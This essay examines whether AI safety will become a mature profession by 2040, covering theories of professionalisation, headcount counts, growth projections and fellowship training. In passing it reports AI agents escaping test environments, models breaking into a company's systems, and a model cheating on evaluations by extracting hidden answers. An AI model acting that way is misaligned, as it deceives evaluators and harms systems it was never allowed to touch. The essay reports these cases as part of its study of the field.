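# Will AI safety become a mature profession by 2040, and what would that require?

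## What would count as a mature AI safety profession?

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes research, testing, auditing, policy and day-to-day operations, and the people who do it work mostly for AI companies, government bodies, universities and non-profit organisations. The name is fairly new. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims to have coined it in 2010, as shorthand for "artificial intelligence safety engineering", when most writers on the subject still called it "machine ethics" or "friendly AI". Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, put the number of people fully engaged in it at about 100, of whom perhaps a dozen had formal training in a relevant field. They gave no source for the 100. (The second author, an M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, looks like a joke.)

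The field has grown a great deal since then, and it is now an occupation, because people earn a living at it. A profession is an occupation that controls a body of specialist knowledge, trains and admits its members, and holds them to a code. Professionalisation is the process of acquiring those features. Sociologists have studied it since the 1930s and disagree about how it works, so any test of whether AI safety has become a mature profession has to start from their disagreement.

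### What AI safety workers do

Technical researchers study how AI systems acquire their behaviour and how to change it. Much of their work concerns alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. A researcher might train a small model to hide a goal from its overseers, then check whether a new detection method finds the goal.

Evaluators and auditors test what an AI system can do and whether its safeguards hold. In a typical job, they put an unreleased model in a sealed computer network, instruct it to break into a server, record how far it gets, and report the result to whoever decides on the release. If the evaluators are independent of the company, this is a third-party audit. AI assurance is the wider activity of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is.

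Policy and governance staff work on the rules. For example, they draft the clause in a bill that defines a "serious incident" and sets the number of days a company has to report one. Safety and security staff inside the companies run the controls. They decide which employees may copy a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) and investigate attempts to copy them without permission.

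In older industries, the closest equivalent to an AI safety professional is the safety practitioner. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 2018) defines this as someone who makes or supports safety decisions: finding hazards, assessing their causes and consequences, designing countermeasures, assuring that the result is safe, or doing research and consultancy for any of these tasks. AI researchers, evaluators and in-house security officers fit that definition, but people who draft legislation fit it poorly.

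That is one reason to expect several professions rather than one. The four groups share a concern more than a set of skills. A good researcher needs years of machine learning and a good drafter needs to know law, so neither could quickly take over the other's job. Auditors would also have a conflict of interest if they belonged to the same close-knit body as the people they audit. Hospitals already work this way, with doctors, nurses and pharmacists looking after the same patient under separate training and separate codes. Trappenburg and Noordegraaf's *Fighting the Enemy Within* points to a rule that makes such arrangements workable, which is that professionals should refer a client to a colleague with a different specialty when the case calls for it. To follow that rule, they have to know the limits of their own competence.

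None of this depends much on how many people do the work. System safety engineering has existed for decades in the car, rail, aircraft and chemical industries, and it employs many people. Yet when Gleirscher and Nyokabi surveyed 124 practitioners online, they found that safety decisions rested mainly on expert opinion and experience from past projects. Their earlier study of practitioners' online discussions found concerns about a lack of safety education and about colleagues who misunderstood their role. A small online survey is thin evidence about a whole discipline, but it is enough to show that a long-established workforce can still rely on individual judgement where one might expect common methods. Actuaries, by contrast, are few compared with software developers, but they sit common exams, answer to disciplinary bodies, and hold some posts that the law reserves for them.

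### How occupations become professions

In *The Professionalization of Everyone* (1964), the sociologist Harold Wilensky disputed the claim, fashionable in the mid-twentieth century, that nearly all skilled work was becoming professional. He studied the history of eighteen occupations and found a typical order of events among those that had become professions. *Professional Occupations and Organizations* (Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick) lists the steps: people start doing the work full time; a training school opens, and then a university course; practitioners form regional and national associations; the state recognises the occupation through licensing; and members adopt a formal code of ethics.

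Most occupations never fully become professions, and Wilensky's explanation for this is the part of his work most relevant to AI safety. An occupation can claim a set of tasks for itself only if its knowledge is neither too general nor too specific. If the knowledge is too general and vague, lay people feel they already have it. If it is too narrow and specific, somebody can write it down as a procedure that anybody can follow. A mixture of book learning and skills picked up through supervised practice justifies a long training. Wilensky (1980) later called this his most original theme in *This Week's Citation Classic*, and was surprised that readers had mostly cited other parts of the article. He was also astonished by how many association leaders had read it and asked him to get them professional status, which he declined to do.

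On this account, one would expect AI safety to acquire courses first, then associations, then perhaps a licence, and to stall somewhere along the way, as most occupations do. The knowledge condition seems hard for it to meet because some of its knowledge is too general and some is too specific. Any newspaper reader has opinions about the dangers of AI, and a script can run a fixed set of test questions against a model. A claim to professional standing would have to rest on the judgement in between, about which tests matter for a model nobody has seen before or whether a model passed for the wrong reason.

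Later sociologists came to distrust this approach. Muzio and colleagues recount how theorists of the 1950s and 1960s kept producing lists of a profession's traits; a 1969 review counted twenty. Critics objected that the lists took an idealised picture of nineteenth-century law and medicine as the standard and left out how particular occupations got their power. The sociologist Everett Hughes decided that "Is this occupation a profession?" was a false question, and that he should ask instead under what circumstances people try to turn their occupation into one. Some of this criticism is unfair to Wilensky, who did explain departures from his sequence by power struggles. But his sequence has a weakness as a recipe, because steps such as opening a course and adopting a code are easy. A determined group could complete most of them in five years without becoming any more trusted.

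Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) starts from the tasks that occupations do. An occupation has what Abbott calls a jurisdiction when others accept its claim to diagnose a certain kind of problem, reason about it and treat it. Jurisdictions are scarce, so occupations compete for them, and one often gains what another loses. They compete in law, in public opinion and in the workplace, and may end up dividing the work or placing one occupation under another. They compete mainly through abstract knowledge, which lets an occupation redescribe another's problem as a case of its own. New technology creates tasks that no occupation yet controls, and occupations then compete to claim them.

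On this view, established occupations can already claim much of the work of AI safety. Machine-learning engineers can treat safety as part of building a product properly. Cybersecurity specialists can claim the hacking tests and the protection of model weights, accounting firms the audits, and lawyers the compliance work. All of them already have clients, and several have credentials. A separate AI safety profession would form only around tasks that these occupations could not do as credibly. The work might therefore be done very well in 2040 without an AI safety profession, an outcome that is hard to describe in terms of Wilensky's steps.

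How widely this picture applies is debatable. Muzio and colleagues point out that much writing on professions assumes independent occupations pursuing their own strategies, as roughly happened in Britain and America. In France the state kept knowledge-based services under its own control, and in China even doctors remain in effect state functionaries. Abbott does count the law as one of the places where occupations compete, so the two accounts differ partly in emphasis. Still, a government that wrote AI auditors into statute could quickly settle what rival occupations might otherwise contest for decades. Another difficulty is that some problems seem to need pooled expertise, and AI safety may well be one of them. Muzio and colleagues note that in health care such collaboration threatens the old boundaries between professions.

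Eliot Freidson's *Theory and the Professions* (1989) defined a profession as an occupation whose members control recruitment, training and the work they do. The alternatives are control by consumers, who pick whomever they like in a market, and control by managers or state officials. Freidson's *Professionalism, the Third Logic* (2001) developed professional control into an ideal type, a deliberately pure model against which to compare real occupations.

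Freidson argued that occupations have knowledge and skill but almost no power of their own, so they must persuade those who do hold power, above all the state, to protect them. To do this, they organise, and their leaders argue that the work is unusually important, that outsiders cannot judge it, and that members will not abuse this protection. Freidson did not take these arguments at face value, and wrote that the claims of professions are "rarely, if ever, matched by their actual performance".

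Freidson's remarks on clients should trouble anyone planning an AI safety profession. He argued that professionals largely decide what to do and how when their clients are many, scattered and individually weak, but that when clients are few, sophisticated, organised and rich, "their clients will call many of the shots". His example came from John Heinz and Edward Laumann's study of Chicago lawyers, in which prestigious lawyers serving corporations had less power over their clients than lower-status lawyers serving individuals and small businesses. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are few and rich, and they understand their own systems better than almost anyone they could hire to check them. Freidson's reasoning suggests that AI safety workers will have high pay, high standing and little control, unless governments, insurers or customers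 also become clients.

Freidson's account has drawn two different complaints. Free-market critics hold that a profession is an ordinary trade with a monopoly. Freidson replied that this overlooks real differences in knowledge, training and organisation, which seems right, though it does not show that the monopoly serves the public. Muzio and colleagues observe that corporate scandals such as Enron could happen only with the acquiescence, if not the complicity, of the professional advisers who should have prevented them. The other complaint is that Freidson's pure type has little to do with how professionals now work. *Hybrid Professionalism and Beyond* describes public services where practice routinely combines autonomy with managerial control, or quality with efficiency. Wilensky had anticipated something similar. His data on 490 professors, lawyers and engineers suggested that bureaucracy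 weakens the ideal of service more than it threatens autonomy. A safety researcher employed by a company may therefore keep her freedom to choose methods but gradually lose the sense that she works for anyone outside it.

### Certificates, licences, registers and accreditation

Arguments about professional standing use four words loosely, and the differences matter a good deal.

Certification is a voluntary credential showing that a person has met a standard. American car mechanics can take exams to become ASE-certified, but mechanics without the certificate may still repair cars. Licensing is a legal rule that only approved people may do certain work or use a certain title. Practising medicine without a licence is an offence, even if the treatment is good. Registration, in its plain sense, puts a name on an official list and tests little or nothing. Home-improvement contractors in Pennsylvania,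 for example, must register with the state and carry insurance, but they need not pass an exam. British nurses also "register" with their regulator, but their registration works as a licence because only approved people may join the register and use the title. Accreditation is an outside body's recognition that an organisation is competent to do its work, such as a laboratory that analyses patients' blood or a school that teaches.

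AI safety could use any of these without the others. An accredited audit firm might employ people with no personal credential, and thousands of people might pay for a certificate that no employer asks for.

### Seven markers of maturity

Lists of traits failed to explain how occupations gain power, but they can still serve as a test of maturity if an outsider can check each item and its absence would make a practical difference. Seven markers meet both conditions.

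Full-time roles are Wilensky's first step. The requirement that they be distinct comes from Abbott, so a job that a neighbouring occupation already holds under another title does not count. All three accounts require a shared body of knowledge, and Wilensky says it must fall in a middle range. The marker of a supervised training route combines Wilensky's schools with his point about learning through supervised practice. It also reflects Freidson's insistence that members of the occupation control the training.

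A body with an enforceable code combines Wilensky's associations with his code of ethics. The code must be enforceable because, as Freidson noted, professions often publish codes to show their concern about abuse, which is different from acting on it. A credential that others rely on replaces Wilensky's licence. Freidson allowed that custom, like law, can protect an occupation's territory, and Abbott treated the workplace and public opinion as places where claims to territory succeed or fail. A licence would therefore meet this marker, as would a voluntary certificate that insurers and employers insisted on.

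The criterion of protected independence also comes from Freidson, who concluded in *Professionalism* that attacks on the professions endanger their ethical independence more than their institutional privileges. By ethical independence he meant their freedom to resist the use of their knowledge purely for profit and efficiency. In AI safety, the test is whether someone can tell a frontier developer that its model is not fit for release and keep the job or the contract.

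None of the three sociologists proposed routine learning from incidents as a criterion. It belongs on the list because AI safety exists to prevent harm, and the occupation can hardly get better at that without studying the harm it failed to prevent. Filing incident reports is not enough. In earlier research, Gleirscher and Nyokabi drew on more than 370 reports of incidents and accidents in aviation, cars and railways, and the reports generally revealed little about the subtler root causes.

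| Marker | Evidence in 2040 that the field had met it |
|---|---|
| Distinct full-time roles | Official job statistics list the role separately, and people change employers while keeping the same job |
| Shared body of knowledge | Rival employers and universities teach from the same core syllabus, and two competent teams testing the same model reach comparable findings |
| Supervised training route | Most newcomers complete a set period of practice under a qualified supervisor who signs them off |
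| Body with an enforceable code | Public records show the body hearing complaints and suspending or expelling members |
| Credential others rely on | Regulators, insurers or most employers turn away people who lack it for at least some defined work |
| Protected independence | Law or contract shields people who report adverse findings, and known cases show the shield working |
| Routine learning from incidents | Developers report incidents as a matter of course, investigators publish causes, and standards and training change in response |

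The thresholds are matters of judgement, and others might set them higher or lower. *Will AI Engineering Become a True Profession*, a blog post by Ambler, a practitioner, about the engineers who build AI systems, also lists seven criteria: a recognised professional body, requisite knowledge, a long period of study, credentials, self-regulation, service to the public interest and a code of conduct. The two lists largely overlap, but the table deliberately omits two of Ambler's items. Service to the public interest is a motive, which outsiders can observe only through things like enforcement and independence, and those have their own rows. Self-regulation is one way of enforcing a code, but a state may do the enforcing instead, as the French and Chinese cases show. Ambler's list includes nothing on incidents or on protecting people who report bad news. Those omissions would matter more for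 people whose job is to find fault with a system than for people whose job is to build it.

Some of the four groups of workers could become mature professions without the others. Auditors most need the credential and the independence, because strangers rely on their findings and cannot easily check them. Researchers may never want a licence. Physics relies instead on doctoral training, peer review and replication, and technical AI safety research could mature in the same way, as a science more than as a profession. Policy staff may remain part of law and the civil service. So AI auditing might be a mature profession by 2040 even if AI safety research is not.

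## How many people work on AI safety, and how many might by 2040?

Official job statistics don't list AI safety separately, so estimates of the field's size rely on informal counts, which vary a lot. Estimates of the number of full-time technical researchers in 2022, for example, ranged from about 100 to about 300.

The most detailed recent count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a forum post from September 2025. McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked in the field, with 620 in technical research and 489 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 he had estimated the total at 400. No newer count of the whole field seems to exist.

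### How McAleese made the count

McAleese counted full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one. He found organisations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up the results. He then visited each organisation's website himself and estimated its FTEs from its team page, LinkedIn and recent publications. He called each estimate an intuitive guess.

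McAleese's technical list has 70 entries. More than half have five people or fewer, and one is a single researcher, Roman Yampolskiy. The largest are the UK government's AI Security Institute with 50 FTEs, Anthropic with 40 and the testing organisation METR with 31. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese said this was a mistake after a reader pointed it out. The corrected version lists Apart once, with 30 FTEs, which lowers the technical total from 620 to 604. The projections below start from 620, and the correction would lower them by less than 3%.

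McAleese also fitted curves to the years from 2010 to 2025. An exponential curve fitted the technical data best, with growth of 21% a year in FTEs and 24% a year in organisations. The 21% is somewhat doubtful because he assumed that every organisation had always had as many people as it had in 2025. Google DeepMind, with 30 FTEs in 2025, is therefore also counted as having 30 in 2010. One reader thought that at most 30 people worldwide were doing this kind of research in 2015, and McAleese agreed that his model's estimate of about 50 was too high.

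Under that assumption, hiring by an existing organisation adds nothing to the growth rate. Anthropic, for example, contributes 40 people in 2021, the year it was founded, and none afterwards. So the 21% measures how fast people founded new organisations, weighted by their size in 2025, and staff numbers probably grew faster. But the 21% could also be too high, because groups that closed years ago are hard to find with a web search in 2025, and the list includes only three closures. If McAleese missed others, the field was larger in the past than he thinks and has grown more slowly.

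For non-technical work, a straight line fitted well, although growth seemed to speed up around 2023. The corrected post also gives non-technical growth of about 30% a year, which is hard to reconcile with a straight line, because adding the same number of people every year makes percentage growth fall. A line from near zero in 2010 to 489 people in 2025 would reach about 1,000 in 2040, while growth of 30% a year from 2025 would reach about 25,000.

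### Who is missing from it

In a comment under the post, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley wrote that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, and that many others work on safety, some of them full time, at places that do not use the label. He also said that Chinese groups were missing and that the figure for his own centre should be about 18 FTEs, not 10. McAleese accepted the first point and said he might add a category for people working on safety elsewhere. He asked readers to send him the names of missing groups.

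The non-technical table has the opposite problem of overcounting. It gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that covers the ethics and humanities of AI as well as its risks. Someone who works there guessed that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant, and expected the same of other broad institutes. McAleese replied that he had already tried to count only the relevant fraction of each institute, but may have overestimated it in some cases. Such disputes can change the totals a lot. When he published his 2022 count of 93 non-technical researchers, one reader went through the organisations one at a time and estimated about 55.

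Another reader noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards every time. His 2022 post gave fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, but his 2025 post gave more than 100. The reader reasoned that McAleese keeps finding people he had missed, so the true figure for 2025 might be 50 to 100% higher than his count. McAleese explained that he had included more organisations and had started assuming that staff numbers stayed constant over time. The second explanation weakens the reader's argument, because that assumption inflates the figures for past years but not the current one.

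The evidence on academics mostly supports the critics. McAleese found 45 researchers on Google Scholar with the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. In a 2024 forum thread, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he wrote that he suspected academic work had grown faster than the new organisations, and that the true number could be much higher than his model implied. Counts of published papers also support the critics. In an informal 2026 project, a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three large machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019. It classed 48 papers from 2022 as AI safety and 744 from 2025. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 from 2026.

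Some of the fifteenfold rise in papers over three years may be relabelling, because the line between safety and ordinary reliability work is blurry and researchers have an incentive to use a fashionable word, but the rise is too large to dismiss. It is less clear what it means for a profession. A machine-learning professor who publishes one safety paper a year adds to knowledge, but she already has an occupation and would have little reason to join a new one. McAleese's narrow count may therefore suit the marker of distinct full-time roles better than a broad one.

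### Company staff and job adverts

AI companies do not publish figures for their safety staff. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked them for numbers and, when she got none, turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Her column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), reported 373 such people among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%, including 119 at Anthropic.

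McAleese's tables give the same four companies 105 FTEs in total, and the two estimates were made only six months apart. Most of the gap comes from different definitions. McAleese set out to count teams working full time on technical safety or governance, and he estimated their size partly from their published research. He also left Anthropic's policy staff out of his non-technical table, which was inconsistent and which he promised to fix. Glass.ai used a much broader definition, which included security staff, people working on users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts and even participants in bug bounties, who are outsiders paid for reporting flaws.

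Mint reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson the estimates were too low but again declined to supply better ones. xAI did not reply. Anthropic objected that all its key teams work on safety and that it has no single safety department. That may well be true, and it would be a sensible arrangement, but if safety is part of every engineer's job, it is hard to call it a separate occupation, and a headcount of safety staff has no clear meaning.

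The largest recent growth figure comes from LinkedIn, whose chief executive, Daniel Shapero, announced at the end of September 2026 that vacancies in AI safety had risen by 91% in a year, according to Exame's *IA cria nova frente de trabalho* (2026). The category is broad. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo described it as ranging from technical research and risk reduction to policy and building safeguards into products. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) gives examples that include an Anthropic analyst who enforces safety rules, including those on child protection, and a Google strategist for child and family safety policy. These jobs look more like the moderation work that internet companies have done for years than like work on serious harm from advanced AI.

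Vacancies also grow faster than staff. Suppose a field has 1,000 people and loses 10% of them each year. To add 200 people, employers advertise 300 jobs, and the field ends the year with 1,200. The next year, they advertise 91% more jobs, or 573. About 120 of those replace leavers, so the field grows by about 450 people, or 38%. This is still very fast, but much less than 91%, and it assumes that employers fill every post.

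| Source | Date | What it counts | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | September 2025 | FTEs at AI safety organisations | 620 technical, 489 non-technical | Leaves out most academics and many company staff |
| Olson, from Glass.ai | March 2026 | People in safety-related work at four companies | 373 | Relies on public profiles and a very broad definition |
| LinkedIn, via Exame | September 2026 | Job vacancies | Up 91% in a year | Does not measure how many people hold the jobs |

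Better methods exist. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, trained a classifier to find AI development jobs in American job postings from January 2010 to February 2026. It found about 1.6 million, and CSET then used employee profiles to estimate the size of that workforce. Nobody seems to have done the same for AI safety. That would be harder because many researchers at AI companies have the title "member of technical staff", which doesn't show what they work on.

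### Past forecasts

McAleese's one tested forecast, from the model in his 2022 post, was 484 technical FTEs for 2025. His new count was 620, so the forecast was 22% too low, or 20% too low against the corrected count of 604. That is respectable for a forecast made three years ahead. Much of the error came from the starting point, because the model gave about 200 researchers for 2022, when McAleese had counted 300. Starting from 300 with the model's growth rate of 28% a year would have given 629.

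The match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because McAleese made both the forecast and the count that tested it, and he added organisations in between, some of which had existed in 2022. Forecasting three years ahead is also much easier than forecasting fifteen. His estimate of the growth rate fell from 28% a year in the first post to 21% in the second, partly because he first assumed that organisations had grown steadily since their founding and then assumed that they had not grown at all. Starting from 620 people, the field would reach 25,000 by 2040 at the higher rate and 10,800 at the lower.

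In his 2022 post, he also forecast 1,000 technical researchers in 2030, although one of the post's charts reached that number in 2028. This may be the only published forecast for 2030. The field could now reach 1,000 by then with growth of only 10% a year. There appears to be no published forecast for 2040.

### From 620 people to 2040

Without a forecast, the obvious approach is to extend the trend. If the technical field grows at a constant annual rate *g* from 620 people in 2025, it will have 620 × (1 + *g*)^15 people in 2040.

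| Annual growth | Time to double | Size in 2030 | Size in 2040 | People added in 2040 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 years | 1,000 | 2,600 | 240 |
| 21% | 3.6 years | 1,600 | 10,800 | 1,900 |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 3,300 | 96,000 | 28,000 |

None of these rates is absurd. The 10% represents a marked slowdown, and 21% is McAleese's fitted rate. The 40% comes from comparing his totals of 400 people in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, though the second count's wider coverage inflates it. A reader of the post guessed that the workforce building more capable AI was growing by 30 to 40% a year, so a safety field that kept pace would end up near the bottom row.

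The largest projection in the table is 37 times the smallest, so the projections are weak evidence about 2040. A better count of today's field would not help much. If McAleese missed half the field, every figure in the table would double, but the growth rate has a much larger effect, and nobody knows it to within ten percentage points. At LinkedIn's 91% growth rate, the technical field would implausibly reach about 10 million people after fifteen years.

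Growth rates also tend to fall as a field gets bigger. At 40% a year, the field would have to add 28,000 people in 2040 alone, about 44 times its entire 2025 workforce. According to Exame, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that jobs for information security analysts, an established occupation with strong demand, will grow by 21% from 2025 to 2035. That is about 2% a year. AI safety is starting from a far smaller base and should grow faster for a while, though perhaps not for fifteen years.

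How many people the work needs is also unclear. When a reader compared the field with the far larger workforce on climate change, McAleese replied that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. His examples were the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers, and CERN, with about 3,000 researchers on site and 15,000 collaborators around the world. He got the figures from ChatGPT, so they are rough. The genome project also had an end point, whereas testing new models has none as long as companies keep releasing them. Demand for testers might therefore keep growing after the main research problems are solved.

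### What could speed growth up or slow it down

Safety incidents could plausibly speed up the field's growth. Glavcom's *Компанії різко збільшили попит на фахівців із безпеки ШІ* links the rise in vacancies to a run of cases in 2026 in which AI agents got out of their test environments, including one in July in which OpenAI's research models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The timing fits, but a year of vacancies is not enough to tell whether companies are building permanent teams or reacting to bad publicity. Legal duties to test and audit models would be a steadier source of demand.

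A shortage of people who can train newcomers may hold growth back. MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors, grew from 15 scholars to 175 fellows and plans to grow tenfold again, according to BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Stories*. Yet applications to MATS are growing by 80% a year and the research talent it deploys by only 25%, according to *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay whose author runs an AI safety organisation and acknowledges the conflict of interest. If the whole technical field grew at 25% a year, it would have about 17,600 people in 2040. AI systems that can do safety research could also reduce the need for people, or change which people the field needs.

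A smooth growth curve also leaves out shocks. Suppose the field grows by 21% every year except one, when a large funder withdraws and a fifth of the jobs disappear. The field would then have about 7,200 people in 2040 instead of 10,800. That is a third fewer, about the same reduction as if growth had been 18% throughout. This assumes that growth returns to 21% straight away, which it might not if the people who left were the ones training newcomers.

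The field is exposed to shocks like this because it depends on few sources of money. Three government bodies, in Britain, the European Union and the United States, account for 135 of the roughly 1,100 people in McAleese's tables. New governments could cut those jobs within a year or two. Private donations look even more concentrated. In the informal survey of conference papers, 120 safety papers named the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgements, while the next most common philanthropic funder had 10 mentions. Acknowledgements are a poor measure of funding, but a gap that wide suggests that a change in Open Philanthropy's priorities could affect much of the field's non-profit work.

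Companies can change course quickly too. Mint recounts that OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team in 2023, promised it 20% of the company's computing power, and dissolved it within a year. The job board run by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives a rough picture of such shifts. The organisation's *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reported fewer safety-relevant vacancies at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. It also noted that the Trump administration had begun looking for federal jobs to cut. The board undercounts senior posts, which employers often fill without advertising.

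A cut at one employer need not shrink the field, because people can move to other safety work. In 2024, McAleese moved the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest safety organisations, from his technical table to his non-technical one, where he listed five people doing advocacy. The field kept some of the institute's staff, but a professional body would consider a researcher who becomes a campaigner to have changed occupation.

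For that reason, the total may matter less than the size of each group within it. In evaluations, where a credential matters most, McAleese's technical table lists only three organisations with a total of 100 FTEs, half of them working for the British government. At the three growth rates above, the 100 would become about 420, 1,700 or 16,000 by 2040. A group of 420 could agree on a common syllabus fairly easily, but it would struggle to pay for examiners and disciplinary hearings from members' subscriptions. It would probably have to join a larger body of accountants, engineers or security specialists and accept some of that body's rules.

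## How long does it take to train an AI safety specialist?

A capable programmer can go from a first course in AI safety to a first research job in one to two years. Learning to supervise other researchers takes several more years, though nobody seems to have measured how many. Training supervisors matters more for 2040, because every new group of trainees needs them and the field has few.

No authority sets the training route. Most technical researchers take an introductory course, then perhaps a bootcamp, then one or more research fellowships, and then a junior job. A doctorate is a slower alternative to the fellowships.

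### From a first course to a first job

Introductory courses cover the main arguments about the dangers of advanced AI and research on how to prevent them. They take several weeks of part-time study and require little beyond interest. BlueDot Impact, the best-known provider, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, according to 80,000 Hours.

People who want to do technical work often go on to a bootcamp. ARENA, in London, lasts four to five weeks and takes engineers who know Python and the basics of linear algebra, calculus and probability. It publishes its whole curriculum, so anyone who doesn't get a place can work through it at home.

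Trainees on a fellowship work full time on a research project under an experienced researcher and usually finish with a paper. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programmes that take people from outside universities and AI companies. Most say that applicants need neither a doctorate nor published machine-learning research.

| Programme | Place | Length | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
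| ARENA | London | 4–5 weeks | Travel, accommodation and meals |
| ERA | Cambridge | 10 weeks | Stipend, meals and transport |
| MATS | Berkeley and London | 12 weeks, with an optional 6–12 months more | $1,250 a week |
| LASR Labs | London | 13 weeks | £15,000 |
| Astra | Berkeley | 5 months | $8,400 a month |
| MATS Residency | Berkeley, London or Washington | 6–24 months | $155,000–$285,000 a year |

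Someone who did ARENA, then MATS, then the MATS extension would spend between 10 and 16 months in training, plus time waiting for programmes to start. MATS closed applications for its winter 2027 cohort on 6 September 2026, and the cohort starts on 19 January, so successful applicants wait at least 19 weeks to begin a twelve-week programme. Anyone who misses the deadline waits for the summer round.

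The MATS Residency suits people who already have a research agenda and want to pursue it with advisers but without close supervision. It takes up to 30 people a year.

A doctorate takes three or four years in Britain and often five or more in America. This is much longer than any fellowship, but the supervisor may know little about safety, and research questions that seemed urgent in the first year may be outdated by the last. Many people skip the doctorate, and Larkin notes that the MATS fellowship frequently leads to a job at an AI company.

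Policy and governance staff have 15 to 20 training fellowships of their own, whose graduates number, at a rough guess, in the mid-hundreds each year. Much of what these people need to know, such as how a bill gets through a committee, is hard to learn by reading, so employers often expect applicants to have interned in government. Some jobs also require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and most policy jobs are in capitals such as Washington or Brussels, so a talented applicant in the wrong country may have no way into the field.

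### Who gets in, and who stays

In spring 2026, a newcomer to AI safety gathered everything she could find from the previous three years on the field's hiring needs. She reported that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships in 2026, and that many of the fellowship programmes accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. The first figure probably comes from Kairos and Constellation, which run training programmes and gave the same range. The second comes from her own unpublished research.

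Larkin cites somewhat higher acceptance rates from an online guide: 3 to 10% at the selective full-time programmes, about 20% at part-time remote ones, and 1.6% at Anthropic's fellowship, which drew more than 2,000 applications. The numbers are hard to reconcile unless people apply many times. If every programme accepted 3% of applications, 2,000 places would imply about 67,000 applications a year.

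Someone who applies to several programmes has a better chance of getting a place than the acceptance rate for a single application suggests. With an independent 5% chance at each of ten programmes, she would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one place. In practice the chances are not independent, because the same weaknesses count against her at every programme. Luck also matters a good deal, since staff with thousands of applications to read can give each one only a few minutes. The reviewer found that many programmes still admitted fewer people than they had room for.

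MATS says that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded organisations. A separate compilation of results from several programmes also found about 80%, although its compiler warned against relying on it. MATS's figures are self-reported, and it selects people who already want to work in the field, so the 80% is weak evidence of how many the programme brought in.

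The 80% rate can't apply to all of this year's 2,000 to 2,500 fellows. If it did, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 workers in a year, but McAleese counted only about 1,100 in the whole field in 2025. Some fellows do two or three programmes in a row, so they are counted more than once. Others will fail to find work, or will find it somewhere McAleese didn't count. The number of fellows is therefore a poor guide to the number of new specialists.

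Similar doubts apply to BlueDot. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of the people BlueDot reached now work full time on AI safety, which would be almost everyone in McAleese's count, so the two must be using different definitions. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that many of these people might have joined the field anyway. It supposes that the courses made each of them around 10% more likely to do so, and therefore credits BlueDot with nearly 100 careers. This method is sensible, but the 10% figure is a guess.

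### What a course can't teach

Courses are good at teaching what is already written down. A diligent student can use ARENA's materials to learn how a language model works, how to examine its internals and how to run a standard evaluation. Some of this takes weeks, and none of it strictly requires a teacher.

In June 2026, the testing organisation METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an unreleased OpenAI model, and found that it cheated repeatedly on difficult tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code to find the answers. A newcomer who had learned only to run the tests might have reported an excellent score. Somebody had to suspect that the score was too good, read through what the model had done, and decide how far to trust the result.

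People mostly learn that kind of judgement by working beside someone who can tell them when they are wrong. They learn to choose a question worth six months of effort, and to know when to abandon it, in the same way. Wilensky thought a profession needed this mixture of book learning and supervised practice, which suggests that the field has a reasonable claim to require long training.

A twelve-week fellowship is long enough for one small project, but a fellow will rarely have time to see a project fail, work out why and start again. Although fellowships are the closest thing the field has to a supervised training route, mentors have no common standard for deciding whether a fellow is competent. Employers asked one recruiter to screen candidates for "taste" and "judgment" without a shared definition of either. Training programmes are hard to design if employers can't say what a trained person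 should be able to do.

### The shortage of mentors

80,000 Hours describes AI safety as having many early-career people and few seasoned managers, so experienced staff sometimes have to manage even when they would be more useful doing something else. Interviews that MATS conducted with hiring managers suggest that employers look for juniors who can contribute with little supervision, because few senior researchers are available to supervise them. The trainees who most need supervised practice are therefore the least likely to get a job that provides it.

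Mentors in the field may have little time for each research fellow. McAleese counted about 600 technical researchers in 2025. If they had taken on all of this year's 2,000 to 2,500 fellows, each would have had roughly three or four to supervise on top of their own work. The real load is lighter, because many mentors are academics or company researchers whom he didn't count, and some fellows take part remotely and part time. But most of the 600 are too junior to mentor anyone.

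Senior researchers can supervise more fellows if research managers share the work. A research manager keeps a project on schedule, notices when a fellow is stuck and handles other tasks that don't require deep technical insight, which leaves the senior researcher free to give advice on the science. Good research managers don't have to be great researchers, but they are among the hardest people to find, according to the spring 2026 review, partly because nearly all the training programmes prepare people to do research themselves.

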